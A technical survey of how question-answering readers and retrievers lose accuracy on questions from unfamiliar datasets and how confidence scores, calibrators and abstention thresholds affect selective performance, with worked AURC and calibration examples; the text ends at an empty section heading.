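# Question-answering models on out-of-distribution questions: how performance falls and what confidence calibration recovers

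## Reading systems, abstention and the measures used

Question answering is the task of returning a short answer to a question in ordinary language. Modern systems are neural networks trained on a dataset of many thousands of questions with known answers. They do well on new questions from the same dataset but considerably worse on questions from another one. Users often ask questions unlike those in the training dataset, so some of the answers will be wrong, and it is important that the system can withhold them.

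Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a system on one dataset, tested it on a mix of that dataset and another, and measured how many questions it could answer at a tolerable error rate. The raw confidence scores did poorly. Correcting them with data from the original dataset helped somewhat, and adding examples from a third dataset helped more. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, later reported that a correction fitted on the original dataset alone kept performance steady as the share of unfamiliar questions grew. Comparing the two results requires knowing what kind of system each group used and what "performance" means.

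### Readers and retrievers

A reader is the component that produces an answer from a passage of text. An extractive reader returns a span, which is an unbroken run of words copied from the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a passage stating that precipitation falls under gravity. When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the reader should return the single word "gravity".

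*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical extractive reader built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. The network takes the question and passage together and computes, for each token of the passage (a word or a piece of one), the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The reader returns the span from token i to token j for which p_start(i) × p_end(j) is largest. A passage of 137 tokens, the average in SQuAD, contains 9,453 possible spans, and the reader always returns one of them because the procedure has no option to return no answer.

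A generative reader writes its answer token by token, so the answer can include words that aren't in the passage. It also doesn't produce a list of alternative answers to compare with the one it gives. Dhuliawala and colleagues used a generative reader called FiD and had to build this list. They took the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, discarded tokens absent from the passages, and found where the most probable remaining tokens appeared in the text. They then scored every continuation of up to ten tokens from each of those positions and kept the ten best spans.

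Both kinds of reader need someone or something to supply the passage. In a retriever-reader pipeline a retriever scores every document in a large collection against the question and hands the top few to the reader. An answer from such a pipeline depends on two uncertain steps, and its probability has two factors:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(documents | question) × P(answer | question, documents)

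where the sum runs over the sets of documents that the retriever might return. Either factor can mislead. For the query "how many episodes of corrie has there been", about a long-running British soap opera, the retriever in Dhuliawala and colleagues' extractive system returned a passage on a different series, *Clarkson*, with probability 0.99. The reader found the word "ten" there and gave it 0.49, so the wrong answer came out with a confidence of 0.49. Their retriever put a suitable passage among its top ten for 77% of questions. For the rest the reader had little chance of being right for the right reason.

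Kamath and colleagues used an extractive reader that always received a passage containing the answer. The other paper's error rates also include the retriever's failures, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

### The datasets and the scoring rule

Six datasets recur in this research. The numbers in brackets are the average question and passage lengths in tokens, as Fisch and colleagues count them.

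- SQuAD (11 and 137): Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia paragraph and asked them to write up to five questions on it and highlight the answers.
- Natural Questions (9 and 153): Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took real queries to Google's search engine, and annotators marked the answers on a Wikipedia page.
- TriviaQA (16 and 784): Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and only afterwards searched the web and Wikipedia for documents containing the answers.
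- SearchQA (17 and 749): Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *SearchQA*, started from question-answer pairs from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and attached about 50 search-engine snippets to each.
- HotpotQA (22 and 232): Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, had crowdworkers write questions on linked Wikipedia paragraphs that a reader can answer only by combining facts from both.
- NewsQA (8 and 599): Trischler and colleagues, in *NewsQA* (2016), showed one group of crowdworkers the headline and summary of a CNN article and let them ask questions, which a second group answered from the full text.

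The question writers had seen the passage in SQuAD and HotpotQA, but not in the other four datasets. Fisch and colleagues converted all six to a common format, in which the answer must appear word for word in the passage and passages are limited to 800 tokens. Kamath and colleagues used these versions, with SQuAD for training and the other five as out-of-distribution data. They kept only the HotpotQA examples that its creators classified as hard.

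The usual score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers after punctuation and "a", "an" and "the" are removed. This rule is strict, even for people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one person's answers on SQuAD as predictions and the other people's as references, the human score was 77.0%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" where the reference had "monsoon trough". The same answers scored 86.8% on F1, a looser measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

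Strict marking also affects the measurement of abstention, because a confident answer that is acceptable but worded differently from the reference counts as a confident error. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors from tests with TriviaQA as the unfamiliar dataset. In 62% of them, the system had given a valid alternative or a slightly different span that deserved credit, so the marking scheme accounts for some of the measured failure of confidence scores.

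### Out-of-distribution and unanswerable questions

A question is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same dataset as the system's training questions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Many papers call the latter "out-of-domain", although the topic need not change (SQuAD and HotpotQA both draw on Wikipedia). According to Fisch and colleagues, two datasets can differ in the source of their passages, the style and origin of their questions, and how the questions relate to the passages (for instance, whether someone wrote the question from the passage). A change of dataset is a convenient but rough proxy for these differences, since some pairs of datasets are much more alike than others.

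Unanswerable questions are a separate case, because no person or program could answer them from the text provided. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 of them to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote them about SQuAD's existing paragraphs and made sure that each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which is the tempting wrong answer. Abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1, and any answer scores 0.

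An OOD question, by contrast, normally has an answer in its passage, and a better reader would find it. The reader being used often finds it too, so abstaining on every unfamiliar question would discard many correct answers. The aim is to abstain on the questions that this reader would answer incorrectly.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether skill at one of these tasks carries over to the other. They took two confidence scores from their work on OOD questions: the reader's own probability, and the output of a calibrator, a small model that predicts whether the reader is right. They declared a SQuAD 2.0 question unanswerable if its score fell below a cut-off, which they chose to give the best result. The calibrator reached 54.0% exact match and the reader's own probability 53.1%, against 48.9% for a baseline that always abstains. The real margin may be even smaller, because 48.9% matches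 the share of unanswerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 test set (4,332 of 8,862), whereas Kamath and colleagues drew their 4,000 questions from the development set, where the share is 50.1%.

Training on unanswerable questions did not help with OOD questions either. On the mixed test, a reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 did about as well as one trained on the original SQuAD, slightly better with the calibrator and slightly worse without it. We can therefore infer little about how a model handles OOD questions from how it handles unanswerable ones, or the reverse.

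In practice, answerable and unanswerable questions are harder to separate. Asai and Choi, in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), examined 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and a multilingual dataset, TyDi QA. Some had an answer on the web that retrieval had missed, others were too ill-defined to interpret, and others rested on a false premise. Questions of the first kind are unanswerable only from the documents provided, which can happen to any question in a retriever-reader pipeline. TriviaQA has a related problem, because Joshi and colleagues matched documents to questions by searching for the answer string. When they checked the web documents, they found that these supported an answer for 75.4% of questions. Perhaps a quarter of the "answerable" TriviaQA questions therefore come with a passage that mentions the answer but doesn't support it.

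### The mixture, the threshold and the curve

Real traffic contains both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The experiments imitate it with a test set from a mixture of two distributions:

p_test = (1 − w) p_ID + w p_OOD

Here w is the OOD share, the fraction of test questions that come from the other dataset. Kamath and colleagues write the same formula with a mixing weight α on the ID part, so w = 1 − α. Most of their results use w = 0.5, with 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from one other dataset. The system receives no label identifying each question's dataset.

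For each question x the system produces an answer and a confidence score c, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The simplest choice is MaxProb, the probability that the model f assigns to its own top answer:

c(x) = max f(y | x), over all candidate answers y

In selective prediction the system answers if c reaches a threshold γ and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold over n test questions:

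coverage = (number of questions with c ≥ γ) / n

selective risk = (number of wrong answers with c ≥ γ) / (number of questions with c ≥ γ)

When the threshold is lowered, the system answers more questions, so coverage rises, and the risk usually rises too. (Dhuliawala and colleagues write that both increase with the threshold, which must be a slip.) At coverage 1 the system answers every question, and the selective risk is its ordinary error rate.

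A plot of selective risk against coverage, for all thresholds, is the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, condenses the curve into one number, which papers give in percent. Lower is better. Kamath and colleagues call it AUC, an abbreviation that elsewhere often means a different area for which higher is better. On a finite test set one can sort the answers from most to least confident, compute the risk r_k among the first k, and take the average:

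AURC = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

With thousands of questions, this average nearly equals the exact area. Someone who has already decided how many errors are acceptable may care more about a single point on the curve, and papers often also report the largest coverage at which, for example, 80% of the answers given are correct.

### Ten answers

Suppose a reader answers ten questions, five from its own dataset and five from another, so w = 0.5. It gets four of the five ID questions and two of the five OOD questions right. The table lists these invented answers in order of confidence, with the coverage and risk when the threshold is just low enough to admit each one.

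| Rank | Confidence | Dataset | Correct | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | ID | yes | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.94 | ID | yes | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | ID | yes | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.86 | OOD | no | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.78 | ID | yes | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.72 | OOD | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.66 | OOD | no | 70% | 2/7 = 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.54 | OOD | yes | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
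| 9 | 0.46 | OOD | no | 90% | 3/9 = 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.26 | ID | no | 100% | 4/10 = 40% |

The AURC, the average of the ten risks, is 18.9%. Random confidences would give an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, and so an expected AURC of 40%, which shows that the scores help rank correct answers above wrong ones. Ranking all six correct answers ahead of the four wrong ones would reduce the AURC to 11.3%, the lowest possible for these answers. The largest coverage with at least 80% accuracy is 60%. Risk does not rise steadily up to that coverage, because the confident error at rank 4 has the most effect when few other answers are in the denominator. Errors ranked early therefore raise the AURC more than those ranked late.

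### Ranking and calibration

That calculation used only the order of the confidences, but calibration concerns their values. Kamath (2020), in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 0.3 probability of rain on ten days. If she is calibrated, it should rain on about three of them. Likewise, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated reader gives a confidence of 0.7 should be right.

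Expected calibration error, ECE, measures the departure from this ideal. One divides the confidence scale into M bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights the gap by the share of answers that fall there:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over bins m = 1 to M

With five bins, the top four answers in the table share the bin from 0.8 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.92 and their accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.17 with a weight of 0.4. The next three answers have a gap of 0.053 and a weight of 0.3. The answers at ranks 8 and 9 have no gap, and the last answer has a gap of 0.26 and a weight of 0.1. The weighted gaps add up to 0.11, or 11%.

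Halving every confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so every risk in the table stays the same and the AURC is still 18.9%. The ECE rises to 27.1% because the reader's confidence is now below its accuracy almost everywhere. A fixed threshold of 0.7, which admitted six answers before, now admits none, but lowering it to 0.35 admits the same six again.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the reader gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because six in ten are right. But the scores would be useless for abstention, because any threshold would admit either all the answers or none. A system can therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate correct answers from wrong ones, or a low AURC even if its stated probabilities don't match its accuracy.

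Calibration can still affect the ranking when the miscalibration is uneven. Kamath points out that a score which is off for one dataset and accurate for another will put answers from the two in the wrong order. In the table, halving only the five OOD confidences moves the error at rank 4 below the correct ID answer at rank 5, and the AURC drops from 18.9% to 16.4%. But this correction requires knowing which questions are OOD, and that information isn't available at test time.

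ECE on a mixed test set can be low even when a model is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. Kamath and colleagues found that at a MaxProb of 0.6, their reader was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions and 45% of OOD ones. A bin with equal numbers of both would have an accuracy of 62.5%, only 2.5 points from its confidence of 60%, even though the confidence would be 20 points too low for the SQuAD questions and 15 points too high for the OOD ones.

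## Why accuracy falls on questions from another dataset

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions and 4,000 from each of the five other datasets. The model answered 80.95% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but no more than 48.43% on any other dataset. They also trained five models, each on SQuAD plus 2,000 examples from one of the other datasets. The table gives the exact match of all six models, in percent.

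| Training data | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 80.95 | 48.43 | 44.88 | 42.78 | 40.45 | 17.98 |
| + 2,000 TriviaQA | 81.48 | 50.50 | 43.95 | 47.05 | 39.15 | 25.23 |
| + 2,000 HotpotQA | 81.15 | 49.35 | 53.60 | 48.18 | 39.85 | 24.40 |
| + 2,000 Natural Questions | 81.48 | 51.43 | 44.38 | 54.85 | 40.90 | 25.95 |
| + 2,000 NewsQA | 81.50 | 50.18 | 42.88 | 47.08 | 44.00 | 20.40 |
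| + 2,000 SearchQA | 81.60 | 56.58 | 44.30 | 47.05 | 40.15 | 59.80 |

Kamath and colleagues concluded that examples from one foreign dataset generally don't help on the others. Across the 20 pairs of different foreign datasets, the average gain is 2.5 points, and accuracy falls in seven. Their conclusion fits HotpotQA and NewsQA, where no pair gains more than half a point. It seems too pessimistic for Natural Questions, where examples from any of the other four add 4 to 5 points, and for SearchQA, where they add 2 to 8. Oddly, 2,000 SearchQA examples helped more on TriviaQA than 2,000 of TriviaQA's own. Each row comes from a single reader, and each score has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, so changes of a point or two mean little.

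In 2019, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues found in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* that question-answering models that did well on SQuAD did poorly on other datasets without training examples from those datasets. Such results from 2019 to 2022 describe models trained on one or a few datasets, and they don't show how accurate current language models are.

### Harder or merely unfamiliar

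A model may score lower on another dataset because the questions are unfamiliar or because that dataset is harder for any model. Separating the two explanations requires the score of a model trained on the second dataset. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained BERT-base on each of five datasets, including unanswerable questions, and tested every resulting model on all five, with passages supplied alongside the questions.

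A reader trained on Natural Questions scored 73.5 F1 on that dataset and 46.3 on TriviaQA, a loss of 27.2 points. A reader trained on TriviaQA itself scored only 58.7 on TriviaQA, so about 14.8 points of the loss reflect that dataset's greater difficulty for this kind of reader, and the other 12.4 reflect the lack of TriviaQA training. A reader trained on SQuAD fell from 75.6 on SQuAD to 48.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 73.5 for the reader trained on Natural Questions. Nearly all of that loss therefore came from the lack of Natural Questions training.

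Training on several datasets at once should make fewer questions unfamiliar. Fisch and colleagues tested this in a competition, the MRQA 2019 shared task. Ten teams trained readers on the six datasets in the table above and submitted them for testing on 12 others, six of which the organisers kept secret. The best system, D-Net from Baidu, combined two large pre-trained models. It averaged 84.1 F1 on the six training datasets and 72.5 on the 12 new ones, while a BERT-base baseline averaged 74.7 and 58.5. (These gaps also mix difficulty with unfamiliarity.)

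The organisers then trained their larger BERT baseline a little further on six of the new datasets, one at a time, mostly with about 1,500 questions each. Its average score rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six, so a generally stronger model helped more than training on a modest number of questions from the target dataset.

The teams that did best on the new datasets had also done best on the old ones. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) examined over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in-distribution performance alone often determines out-of-distribution performance. Models prompted with few or no examples were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones.

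### The passages

Two datasets usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference lowers accuracy. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, changed only the source of the text. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The crowdworkers' instructions and interface were nearly the same as SQuAD's, and the passages were about as long.

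Researchers ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on new questions about text from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon. Scores on the new Wikipedia set were on average within 1.5 F1 points of the original ones, so the procedure for collecting questions had changed little. The average loss was 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on those three sources, so the new texts were not much harder for people.

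It is still unclear why the models did so much worse on the Reddit and Amazon questions. Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, by the grammatical similarity between the question and the answer sentence, and by the reasoning required. For each grouping, they calculated how far scores would fall if the proportions of the groups changed but accuracy within each group did not. Answer type and grammatical similarity each explained a small fraction of the loss, and reasoning explained almost none, so most of the loss must have come from models doing worse on questions of the same kind.

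Models that scored higher on SQuAD lost less. On the Amazon test set, a model with 77.2 F1 on SQuAD lost 21.0 points, and one with 94.9 lost 9.2. This gives some reason to expect the gap to shrink as models improve, at least when only the text changes.

Passage length also affects accuracy. An average TriviaQA passage contains about 33 times as many possible spans as an average SQuAD passage. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the MRQA baseline cuts a long passage into overlapping windows, finds the best span in each, and returns the one with the highest score overall. Fisch and colleagues trained it only on windows that contained the answer, so at test time it also has to score windows without the answer, which were absent from its training. When a team from Apple included examples without an answer in its training data, F1 rose by up to 1.5 points on unfamiliar datasets.

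Passage length can't be the main cause, though. Kamath and colleagues tested a model trained on SQuAD on five other datasets, and it did best on TriviaQA, which has the longest passages of the five.

### The questions and the reasoning they require

The SQuAD reader scored 30 points lower on SearchQA than on TriviaQA, even though SearchQA's passages also come from the web and are almost as long. One difference is that SearchQA's questions are *Jeopardy!* clues, which often aren't phrased as questions. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a clue that he wrote *The Dangerous Summer*, about rival bullfighters, while in Spain in 1959. The expected answer is Hemingway, but the clue has no "who" to show that the answer is a person.

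Reader models rely on the first word of a question. Sen and Saffari's Natural Questions reader scored 50.3 F1 when given only that word, compared with 73.5 when given the full question. The loss of this cue may explain part of the SearchQA result. It may also explain why training on 2,000 SearchQA examples raised exact match from 17.98% to 59.80%. The model probably didn't learn much about reading from so few examples. It more likely learned what kind of answer a clue requires, or how the search snippets are laid out, but no experiment has separated these explanations.

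Datasets also differ in how closely their questions follow the wording of the passage. Someone who writes a question with the passage in view tends to reuse its words, and a model can then find the answer by matching them. Sen and Saffari measured the share of each question's words that also appear in the passage. When that share was higher, more of their five models answered correctly. The effect reversed on unanswerable questions, because high overlap led models to give an answer where none existed.

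Questions written independently of the passage are not necessarily harder. In the MRQA competition, D-Net averaged 73.0 F1 on the five new datasets with such questions and 72.2 on the other seven. But four of its six training datasets also had independently written questions, so it had trained on many of them, unlike a model trained only on SQuAD.

The evidence on reasoning is less clear. HotpotQA's questions are supposed to require combining two facts, and SQuAD gives little practice in this. The table fits that explanation, since HotpotQA's own examples raise accuracy by 8.7 points and examples from every other foreign dataset slightly lower it. However, Kamath and colleagues looked at 100 HotpotQA questions that the reader answered correctly but with too little confidence to pass the threshold. In 65 of them, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage. For example, one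 question asks for a length, and the passage contains only one length. A reader can answer such a question correctly without combining facts, so a HotpotQA score is a poor measure of whether a reader can reason in two steps.

Training on a type of reasoning also transfers unevenly. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, trained models on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets. HotpotQA, which requires multi-step reasoning, was the best training set for DROP, a dataset of questions about quantities that often need several steps too. But accuracy dropped sharply when models were transferred between HotpotQA and WikiHop, although both require multi-step reasoning over Wikipedia.

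### The form of the answer

Datasets differ in what counts as an answer and how much of the text to include. By Sen and Saffari's count, the average answer has two words in TriviaQA, three in SQuAD, and four in Natural Questions and NewsQA. In QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions about Wikipedia articles, it has 14. A reader trained to return short names will often find the right place in a QuAC passage but return too little of the text. Readers trained on other datasets scored at most 21.6 F1 on QuAC, though even the reader trained on QuAC scored only 33.3.

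The types of answers in the training data also affect accuracy. Dua and colleagues tested this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, by generating extra training questions and varying only the choice of answers. With answers drawn at random, the reader scored 33.5 F1. It scored 41.3 when the answers had the same mix of types (people, organisations and so on) as BioASQ's own. A developer wouldn't normally know this mix in advance, but drawing equally from every type doesn't require knowing it and gave 39.1.

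### Retrieval

A system that has to find its own passages can also fail before the reader starts. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, tested a retriever-reader pipeline trained on Natural Questions, with Wikipedia as its collection. It got an exact match of 32.9% on Natural Questions and 33.6% on TriviaQA, so it lost nothing by the change. On HotpotQA it got 24.9%, and on SQuAD only 12.4%. (These are the scores when the system compares spans across ten passages. Choosing the best passage first changes them by at most 2.3 points.)

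The order reverses when the passage is supplied. Sen and Saffari's Natural Questions reader lost 27.2 F1 points on TriviaQA, and its best score on a dataset it wasn't trained on was 53.5, on SQuAD. The measures and dataset versions differ, so the sizes of the losses aren't comparable, but the reversal is too large to dismiss. A likely reason is that trivia writers include enough names and details to search for, while SQuAD's crowdworkers had the paragraph in front of them and could leave such details out. For example, one question that Miller and colleagues collected by the same method, "The author believes his family could fill a team of which sport?", doesn't have enough detail for anyone to find the right article.

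It is hard to tell a retriever's errors from a reader's. Dua and colleagues trained a FiD reader mainly on Natural Questions and tested it on seven datasets, with text from sources such as biomedical abstracts, news, Reddit and Japanese law. They counted a retrieval as successful if the answer string appeared anywhere in the top 100 passages. One retriever they tested was BM25, a standard method that matches words and needs no training. On Quasar-S, a set of questions about software, BM25 succeeded about 83% of the time by this measure, but the reader's F1 was about 11.

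Those two numbers probably overstate the reader's role by making it look like the cause of almost all the errors. The researchers inspected 50 wrong answers from each dataset for which the retrieved passages contained the answer string. In about 65% of these cases, the passage did not answer the question. For example, when a question about the president's office in the White House had the answer "oval", retrieval was counted as successful for a passage about a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to the East Wing.

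Further training could still improve the reader considerably on Quasar-S. Dua and colleagues showed a large language model eight examples from the dataset and had it write several thousand training sentences like them. Training on these sentences raised the reader's F1 from 10.2 to 34.2.

Retrievers that learn from examples also do worse on unfamiliar text. Spider, the best of four retrievers on Natural Questions, did about 40% worse on NewsQA and about 28% worse on Quasar-S. Dua and colleagues traced its errors to two causes. It favoured short passages when the collection contained passages of many lengths, and excluding those under 50 words restored its performance on its original data. It also treated words as having the sense most common in its training text, so "plant" meant a power plant even when the new collection was biomedical. BM25 was the most consistent across the datasets.

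### Marking

Some of the measured loss arises because the marking rule rejects acceptable answers. Kamath and colleagues found that 62% of the TriviaQA errors they inspected deserved credit, and that 34% of 100 confident errors on HotpotQA were valid alternatives or slightly different spans. Both samples came from the most confident errors, where acceptable answers are probably more common than among errors in general, so these percentages can't reliably correct the scores in the table. SQuAD also has an advantage under exact match because its test questions come with several accepted answers, which gives a model more chances to match one.

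Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in which one version of XLNet, a pre-trained model similar to BERT, lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times* questions. Many of its answers must have overlapped with the reference answers without being identical to them. Standardising the punctuation did not remove the loss, and other versions of XLNet with similar SQuAD scores did not have this problem.

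However, stricter marking on unfamiliar datasets can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Even by F1, the models' scores fell almost six times as much on the Amazon questions as human scores did.

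## How a growing out-of-distribution share changes selective performance

When OOD questions make up more of a test set, the reader gives more wrong answers that should be withheld. Its confidence scores can also become worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones, because the same score may correspond to different accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Both changes raise the AURC. A better confidence score can improve the ranking but can't correct the extra wrong answers, so it helps to calculate separately how much they add to the AURC.

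### The lowest possible AURC

Let a_ID and a_OOD be the reader's accuracy on the two datasets. Its error rate on a mixture is

e = (1 − w)(1 − a_ID) + w(1 − a_OOD)

which rises in a straight line with w whenever the OOD accuracy is lower. Kamath's SQuAD reader was right on 80.95% of SQuAD questions and 48.43% of TriviaQA questions, so its error rate on mixtures of the two goes from 19.05% at w = 0 to 51.57% at w = 1.

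Even a perfect confidence score would have a higher AURC as a result. Such a score places every correct answer above every wrong one. As the threshold falls, the system at first answers only questions that it gets right, and the selective risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − e. After that, every further answer is wrong. At a coverage c beyond this point, a fraction 1 − e of all questions has a correct answer and the rest of c has a wrong one, so

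risk(c) = 1 − (1 − e)/c, for c > 1 − e

The AURC floor is the area under this curve from c = 1 − e to c = 1. The constant term contributes e, and the other term contributes (1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is negative:

AURC floor = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, derived this formula for image classifiers. They wrote the floor as an exact sum over the test examples, then approximated the sum by the integral. For a classifier that got about 29% of 10,000 test images wrong, the sum was 0.04802 and the integral was 0.04800. The approximation is poor on very small test sets. For the ten invented answers in the earlier AURC example, the exact floor is 11.3%, but the formula gives 9.4%.

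Random confidences give an upper reference point for the AURC. They put the answers in random order, so the first k are a random sample of all the answers and have expected risk e for every k. The AURC is the average of these risks, so its expected value is also e. A confidence score that is at all useful should therefore have an AURC between the floor and e. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same random baseline.

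The perfect score also determines the highest possible coverage at a target accuracy t. Once all the correct answers are included, accuracy at coverage c is (1 − e)/c, so it stays at or above t up to a coverage of (1 − e)/t, or 100% if the reader's overall accuracy already exceeds t. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the same bound.

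The table shows the results of these formulas for mixtures of SQuAD and TriviaQA. All figures are percentages and are the author's own calculations from the two accuracies.

| OOD share w | Error rate, and expected AURC of a random ranking | AURC floor | Difference | Best coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 27.2 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 28.2 | 80.9 |
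| 0.75 | 43.4 | 11.2 | 32.2 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 51.6 | 16.5 | 35.1 | 60.5 |

The error rate grows by a factor of 2.7 and the floor by a factor of more than eight. For small e the floor is roughly e²/2, so each additional point of error raises it more than the last. A plot of AURC against w will therefore curve upwards even if the confidence scores are perfect at every w.

Kamath and colleagues published a "best possible" AURC for their equal mixtures, averaged over the five OOD datasets, which makes it possible to check the formula. It gives floors of 7.1% for TriviaQA, 7.9% for HotpotQA, 8.4% for Natural Questions, 9.0% for NewsQA and 15.7% for SearchQA. Their average is 9.64%, exactly the published value. The best coverage averages 74.91% at 80% accuracy and 66.59% at 90% accuracy, compared with published values of 74.92% and 66.59%. (One has to average the five floors. Putting the average accuracy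 into the formula gives 9.39%, because the floor isn't linear in e.)

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is likely to reach the floor. Reaching it requires a score that identifies every error, including lucky guesses and answers marked wrong only because the reference is worded differently. The reader's MaxProb had an average AURC of 20.54% on these mixtures, about 11 points above the floor.

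### One score with two meanings

Part of that gap comes from comparing answers across datasets. Kamath and colleagues found that MaxProb is lower on average for OOD questions than for SQuAD questions, but not low enough to reflect their lower accuracy. At a MaxProb of 0.6, for example, accuracy is about 80% on SQuAD questions and 45% on OOD questions.

Overconfidence need not hurt selective performance when all the questions come from one dataset, because only the order of the scores matters. If OOD answers with a score of 0.9 are right more often than those with 0.6, raising the threshold removes the worse answers first, even if both scores are far too high. Overconfidence becomes a problem when the same threshold is applied to a mix of OOD and ID answers.

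The small example below shows the size of the effect. Kamath and colleagues measured the accuracies at 0.6, but those at 0.9 are invented.

| Dataset | MaxProb | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.9 | 100 | 95 |
| ID | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
| OOD | 0.9 | 100 | 65 |
| OOD | 0.6 | 100 | 45 |

Within each dataset, the answers with the higher score are more accurate, so MaxProb ranks the two groups correctly. On the mixture, a threshold of 0.9 admits 200 answers, of which 40 are wrong, giving 80% accuracy at 50% coverage. Admitting any of the answers with a score of 0.6 would be expected to push accuracy below 80%. If the system instead ranked the four groups by their actual accuracy, it would answer all the ID questions before any OOD ones, and could then add the OOD answers with a score of 0.9. It would give 300 answers with 60 errors, which is also 80% accuracy, but at 75% coverage.

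With the answers inside each group in random order, the expected AURC is 22.7% for MaxProb and 14.0% for the better ranking, compared with a floor of 4.6%. Even a system with an exact reliability estimate for each group would therefore be more than nine points above the floor, because it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a group.

Rabanser and Papernot point out that rescaling the scores cannot fix this if their order stays the same. A calibrator therefore needs other information that differs between ID and OOD questions.

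Knowing which dataset a question came from isn't enough to rank answers well by confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained a detector to recognise SQuAD questions and used its output as the confidence score. Its average AURC was 24.23%, worse than MaxProb's 20.54%, and its coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 48.2% for MaxProb. On the same five mixtures, a perfect detector that put all SQuAD answers first and ordered the answers within each dataset at random would have an expected AURC of 25.5%, compared with 40.1% for a completely random ranking. Separating the datasets is therefore much better than ranking at random, but MaxProb does better still because it also ranks answers within each dataset.

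### Which questions the system withholds

Kamath and colleagues also found that when MaxProb's threshold gave 80% accuracy overall, 61.6% of the answered questions were from SQuAD and 38.4% were OOD. Accuracy was 92.5% on the SQuAD questions and 58.0% on the OOD questions. For a calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset, the SQuAD share was 67.6%. They concluded that MaxProb answers too many OOD questions and too few in-distribution ones.

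MaxProb answered 48.2% of all questions and the calibrator answered 56.1%. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half were OOD. A rough calculation from these averages gives MaxProb coverage of about 59% on SQuAD questions and 37% on OOD questions, compared with about 76% and 36% for the calibrator. Nearly all the extra coverage therefore came from SQuAD questions that MaxProb had left unanswered. The same happens at 90% accuracy, where the calibrator answered about 46% of SQuAD questions, compared with 29% for MaxProb, and about 13% of OOD questions, compared with 14%.

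At a fixed target accuracy, the main effect of overconfidence on unfamiliar questions is that the system correctly answers fewer familiar ones. OOD errors that pass the confidence threshold count toward the errors the target allows, so the threshold has to be higher, and the system withholds some correct answers to familiar questions. Someone who asks only the kind of question the system was trained on would see it abstain more often because of other people's questions.

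### Several accepted answers

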